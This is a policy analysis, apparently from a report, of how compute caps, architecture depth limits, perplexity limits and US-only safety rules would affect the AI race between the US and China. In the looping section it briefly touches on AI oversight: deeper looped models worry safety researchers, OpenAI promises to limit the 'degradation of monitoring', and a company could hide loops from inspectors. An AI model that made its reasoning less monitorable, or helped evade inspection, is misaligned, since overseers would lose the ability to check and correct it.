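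Looping works better in mixture-of-experts models, which the leading Chinese developers use, than in dense models. *SMELT* (2026), by researchers at Tsinghua University, ByteDance and other organisations, compares looped and ordinary models with nearly the same compute per token, number of parameters and cache size. In one comparison, the ordinary model had 12 layers with 192 experts each, while the looped model ran the middle six layers twice. The researchers made the looped model's layers narrower to offset the extra computation, then gave each layer 288 experts to replace the lost parameters. This would not work in a dense model, where every added parameter also adds computation.

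Looping saved 7% to 10% of training compute at 10²⁰ operations, depending on the share of experts in use, and 15% to 18% at 10²¹ operations. The gain therefore grows slowly with scale. A developer with ten times the compute gets an extra gain of about 1.1x, compared with 2.6x for the move from LSTMs to Transformers. In the formula, 1.1x corresponds to about two weeks of progress.

If these savings applied to the leading developers, a joint ban on looping would delay American developers by three to four weeks and Chinese developers by about two. Looping would then be much closer to a design that helps equally at every scale than to one that only American developers can use.

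However, the leading developers train much larger models. The biggest runs in *SMELT* used 2.2 × 10²¹ operations, and DeepSeek used nearly two thousand times as many for R1. *SMELT* projects savings of 20% to 24% at 10²² operations, but the uncertainty range is 0% to 51% for the models that use the smallest share of their experts. Even if the gain kept growing at the projected rate, it would not reach 2x before about 10²⁸ operations, or 2,500 times the compute used for R1.

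These savings may understate the benefits, because they are based on how well a model predicts text. The looped models in *SMELT* did better on other benchmarks than their text prediction would suggest. Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026) found in *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* that, with equal training compute, a looped model matched an ordinary one about twice its size on reasoning tests. But the looped model needed extra compute to run, and in their analysis the benefit of adding loops approached a limit.

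None of these tests found savings close to the 50% to 90% that Kahn reports. That figure may come from studies that compared models with equal numbers of parameters, a comparison that makes looping look more efficient than it is.

More looping does not seem to produce larger savings. In *SMELT*, two loops did better than three or four, and running the middle half of the layers twice did better than running all of them twice. A depth limit could therefore allow the most efficient version tested so far, which increases a model's depth by only half, and still prohibit the much deeper models that worry safety researchers.

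Looping could be more useful to developers that are short of memory. *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared a looped model with 20 billion parameters to an ordinary one with 30 billion. The looped model performed better after about the same training time, although it did roughly 1.4 times as many operations per token. It needed less memory during training, so each chip could process more text at once and work faster.

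If memory limits the size of the model, extra compute also makes more loops worthwhile, according to both Xiong and colleagues and *Parcae* (2026). A Chinese developer with too little high-bandwidth memory might therefore lose more from a ban than the two-week estimate suggests, though nobody has tested this on Huawei's chips.

### Copying and hiding a design

Developers in both countries can learn how to build a looped model from published papers, and they may not need to train a new one. *Unlocking the Power of Loops in Pretrained LLMs with Loop Residuals* (2026) describes adding loops to Alibaba's finished Qwen3 models with further training. Adding loops this way makes a ban harder to enforce by watching for large training runs, although Nanbeige's developers got better results by training with loops from the start.

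Secrecy does not reliably stop ideas from spreading either. In the ChinaTalk interview, Heim said that anyone who went to the right parties in San Francisco could leave with "huge compute efficiency multipliers".

Violations would be easier to find in open-weight models, because anyone can inspect their architecture, and most leading Chinese models have been open. For a closed model such as Astra, outsiders depend on leaks and company statements. Inspectors would need access to closed models in both countries and would have to check how companies run them as well as how they train them, because a company might increase the number of loops after an inspection.

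The more compute a design saves, the stronger the incentive to cheat. If the savings reported in *SMELT* held, a Chinese developer that secretly kept looping after American developers stopped would gain a few weeks at most. With a design that was twice as efficient, it would gain 3.3 months, the same as if the limit had covered only the United States. An American developer that cheated could widen its lead by the same amount.

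So far the main restraint on Astra's successors is OpenAI's own promise that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit", which Gizmodo quotes from Astra's system card. OpenAI has not explained what that limit is. If companies published the depth of their models, as Redwood wants, outsiders could see whether it was rising, and no developer in either country would have to give up an efficient design.

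## Who would be slowed by compute caps that cover both countries

A compute cap that covers both countries slows only the developers who would otherwise exceed it. For now those are mainly American, so most caps would slow the United States more than China. Other limits would distribute the slowdown differently. An equal percentage cut preserves the American lead, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants to slow American labs while tightening chip controls on China.

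### How an equal cap shrinks the American lead

Suppose the largest American training runs use 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the largest Chinese runs use 5 × 10²⁵, and both governments agree to a cap of 10²⁶. The American developer must cut its next run to a fifth of the size, which lowers capability in the formula by 1.6a (a × ln 5). The Chinese developer is at half the cap and loses nothing. The gap between their new models falls from 2.3a to 0.69a.

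If Chinese runs grow 4x a year, they reach the cap after six months. From then on, both developers train with the same amount of compute, and the one with the more efficient methods leads.

The American developer would still have the model it trained before the cap. If efficiency triples each year, it would take almost 18 months (ln 5 ÷ ln 3 = 1.46 years) before either developer could match that model with 10²⁶ operations. Without a cap, the Chinese developer would match it in 11 months. The cap ends the American lead, but it delays China's arrival at today's American level by more than six months.

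These are round figures, and the Chinese figure may be too high. DeepSeek pre-trained V4-Pro with only about 10²⁵ operations, estimated using the common rule of six operations per parameter per token. A developer starting at that level would need 20 months to reach the cap.

A cap on single runs also does not limit the rest of a developer's compute. American developers would still have about ten times as much compute as Chinese developers for experiments and serving users, so they might find efficiencies sooner. If that made them 1.5 times as efficient, the capability gap would be 0.41a, down from 2.3a. The lag would still be four to five months, because under a cap models improve only as fast as efficiency does.

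### Percentage cuts and capability limits

If both developers instead made their runs five times smaller, each would lose 1.6a and the gap would stay at 2.3a. China would have little reason to accept such a deal, since it would give up as much progress as the United States and remain just as far behind.

A limit on capability works more like a cap. If nobody could train a model better than today's best American one, American developers would have to stop at once. Chinese developers would catch up in about 11 months, or somewhat later if they depend on learning from new American models.

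The table compares these limits for new models only and assumes that both developers are equally efficient.

| Limit | Immediate American loss | Immediate Chinese loss | Capability gap at first | Capability gap after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 10²⁶ operations | 1.6a | None | 0.69a | None |
| Cap of 10²⁴ operations | 6.2a | 3.9a | None | None |
| Runs five times smaller in both countries | 1.6a | 1.6a | 2.3a | 2.3a |
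| No model better than today's best American one | None | None | 2.3a | None |

### The draft agreement of November 2025

The cap of 10²⁴ operations comes from a draft treaty by researchers at MIRI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need no permission. The aim is to keep developers from building AI that is much smarter than people at every mental task until they can do so safely, which might take decades.

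DeepSeek used four times the proposed limit to train R1, so the cap would restrict leading developers in both countries. In the illustrative scenario, American training runs would become 500 times smaller and Chinese runs 50 times smaller.

The draft would also forbid anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, together outside a monitored facility. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000. At peak speed they would need about a year to perform 10²⁴ operations, but less than four days to perform 10²². The chip limit would therefore help enforce the ban on large runs much more than it would help enforce the monitoring of medium-sized ones.

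Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well, because better algorithms would increase capability even if compute were limited. They assume the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third of its previous level each year. The largest cluster that is safe to leave unmonitored would then shrink just as fast, from 16 H100s to one in about two and a half years. Eventually, ordinary home computers would be powerful enough to be dangerous.

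A sudden advance might come without the warning that steady progress would give. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone reduced the compute needed 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of progress. They also worry that approaches other than deep learning might need far less compute. Chip limits would not stop much of this work. About half of the innovations in Barnett's study needed eight H100s or fewer, and the draft would leave twice that many unmonitored.

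To enforce the research ban, governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. According to the draft, this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would also check that medium-sized runs used only approved methods. Safe, specialised applications such as self-driving cars would be exempt.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". The U.S. would lose its lead in new models, which would all be about equally capable, but the draft agreement lets people keep using existing ones. If the cap and the research ban both held, neither country could train anything better than the best American model at the time of signing. That would keep American developers from moving further ahead and Chinese developers from catching up.

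The United States would also keep its chips under a cap. One objection to such an agreement is that a country could leave it and quickly build dangerous AI, because the hardware would still exist. American developers have about ten times as much compute as Chinese ones, so they could do this on a larger scale. The cap would only suspend their hardware advantage, whereas Plan A, the scenario that favours larger training runs over better algorithms, would let them keep using it.

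Each government would probably suspect the other of hiding chips, so the draft relies on inspectors with physical access to the chips. Smuggling would make inspection harder in China, where nobody has a reliable count of restricted Nvidia chips.

### Perplexity as a shared limit

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed a limit based on capability. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" and promise not to cross them until they understand their models and can monitor them better.

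Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pre-training. The developer gives the model text it has not seen before and records the probability, p, that it assigned to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average of −ln p over all the tokens, and

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, and lower is better for both. OpenAI runs the test on internal code that it keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and had fallen to about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics. Perplexity therefore fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

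OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea in a post on 30 November. The post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

Unlike a compute cap, a perplexity limit does not loosen as efficiency improves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who prefers it to compute alone for this reason. But Mowshowitz also points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit at GPT-4's level would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time.

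Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss "an excellent research tool" but objects that it does not account for reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a later reasoning model, o3, scores 149 with a similar loss.

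Kaplan expects a limit on pre-training alone would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. Labs could also look for better training methods while the limit is in place. Each lab measures loss on its own code, so nobody can compare OpenAI's loss figures with Anthropic's.

It looks possible to compare models by their perplexity. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the perplexity of 19 open-weight reasoning models on the same sets of recent text and corrected for differences in how the models divide text into tokens. Perplexity and release date together predicted the models' scores on Epoch AI's index well, and the type of text made little difference.

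Ivanov's main finding supports Kaplan's objection about reinforcement learning. At a fixed perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall (uncertainty range 35% to 75%). A perplexity limit could therefore slow progress by about half at most. This estimate may not apply to closed American models or to labs trying to get around a limit.

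If the ratio does apply in both countries, a perplexity limit could halve the gap in index points without changing the lag in months. At 14 index points a year, China's average lag of seven months is a gap of about eight points. Suppose half of that gap comes from pre-training and half from later training. With American pre-training frozen, Chinese developers would close the four points from pre-training in seven months. The other four would remain, because both countries would still be improving their later training at the same rate. Progress would by then be half as fast, so a four-point gap would still be a lag of seven months.

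American developers might even widen the remaining gap, because they have more compute that they could move from pre-training to reinforcement learning.

Labs could also manipulate the perplexity measure. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might miss subtler ones, such as an unusual training objective.

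A more serious problem for the balance between the two countries is what Larsen and colleagues call an overhang, in which labs keep discovering better algorithms that the limit does not let them use. If someone leaked or stole those algorithms, developers outside the agreement could use them immediately, so a Chinese developer that had not signed would benefit from American research without facing the limit. If everyone had signed and the agreement then collapsed, American developers could use the algorithms they had accumulated with more compute. Larsen and colleagues still think the proposal would do more good than harm, but they would prefer to limit algorithmic progress too.

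### Amodei's plan and Beijing's reply

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) proposes slowing AI development in three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risks, and he wants to gain this time without giving up "the United States' lead in AI".

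Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects, as Bauschard (2026) reports in *The Race to What?*. If the lead is seven months and American developers work at half speed while Chinese developers keep their current pace, the lead will be gone in 14 months.

Chip controls that halved China's compute would add 3.3 months to the lead, which would allow almost seven more months at half speed. Amodei asked the US government to stop the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to act against smuggling and remote access. It restricted remote access two months later.

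*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines legislation for American developers. The legislation includes risk assessments, outside testing and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers use a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still wants to work with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". He rejects a complete pause as neither feasible nor desirable.

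China's commerce ministry called the September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, said Amodei asks for China's cooperation while trying to hold it back. The telecoms analyst Ma Jihua predicted that "no company will actually slow down", according to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times.

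Ma's prediction does not fit OpenAI's account. The company says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and that the pause hurt its competitive position. The complaint about the American lead is harder to dismiss, because Amodei openly wants to preserve that lead and his plan would restrict China's compute whether or not China slowed down. But the complaint does not apply to every slowdown, since an equal cap would shrink the lead. Some American politicians fear a similar outcome. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said in September that a moratorium would make the United States lose its competitive edge over China.

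Bauschard thinks Amodei has not explained which capabilities matter or how a lead in them would turn into military dominance. He also warns that a very large American lead could provoke the conflict it is meant to prevent if Beijing decided to act before the lead became permanent.

### The cost of American safety rules

Safety rules that apply only in the United States would slow only American developers, but perhaps by very little. In late 2025, the blogger Scott Alexander estimated the effect of laws such as California's SB 53 in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. These laws require large developers to publish safety policies, test for dangerous abilities and report serious problems.

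Alexander guessed that the testing would cost a company like OpenAI $25 million, against at least $25 billion to train GPT-6, or about 0.1% of the training cost. People at AI labs told him that most of the burden would come from complexity, staffing and delays, and suggested 1% instead. He added another 1% for future requirements, such as outside audits and checks on where chips are. That 2% loss of compute would reduce a tenfold American advantage to about 9.8-fold and, according to the formula, set a developer back by three days.

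Alexander argued that chip exports matter far more. He cited projections by the Institute for Progress in which the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 without smuggling, 10 times as much with it, and only about twice as much if the US government allowed large sales of advanced chips. Going from a tenfold advantage to a twofold one would shorten the American lead by almost eight months. He also thought safety rules might help the United States, for instance by making it harder for Chinese spies to steal models.

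Rohit Krishnan replied in *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* that direct costs are a poor measure of how much rules slow an organisation. Facebook's lawyers make up about 2.5% of its staff, but in his view they slow the company by much more than that. Compliance work can delay each round of experiments and deter talented recruits, and governments rarely remove rules. Krishnan concluded that the effect depends on the particular rule, how quickly China can catch up and whether AI starts to improve itself. If AI does start to improve itself and the race is close, each month of delay could matter.

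The disagreement is mostly about delay. If effective compute grows 12x a year, a rule that delayed every American model by one month would do as much harm as losing 19% of compute, about ten times Alexander's estimate. Neither writer had evidence on how long such delays would be. Alexander's figure is plausible for the disclosure and testing laws he discussed, but it does not cover Amodei's newer proposal. If American progress stopped during a wait of 60 to 90 days, each wait would set it back 20 to 30 times as long as the three days Alexander estimated. The actual setback would be smaller, since researchers could keep working with existing models.

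### Limits on the United States alone

A complete American pause would reduce the American lead much more than safety rules would. Scher and colleagues estimate that the closest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, though overtaking American models might take longer.

Local opposition to data centres also affects only the United States. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states opposed data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. Opponents worried about utility bills, water use and air pollution, not competition with China.

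These votes slow American developers more if sites and electricity are scarcer than chips, because each rejected project then leaves chips uninstalled. If chips are scarcer, a company that cannot build in one town can install the same chips in another and lose only some time. It may also find space abroad, in data centres that the November export rule has closed to Chinese customers.

If local opposition slowed the growth of American compute from 4x to 3x a year while Chinese compute kept growing 4x, China would gain about 1.4 months on the United States each year, as much as it would lose if the growth rates were reversed. There is no sign yet of a slowdown that large. The biggest American technology companies still planned to spend far more on capital projects in 2026 than in 2025.
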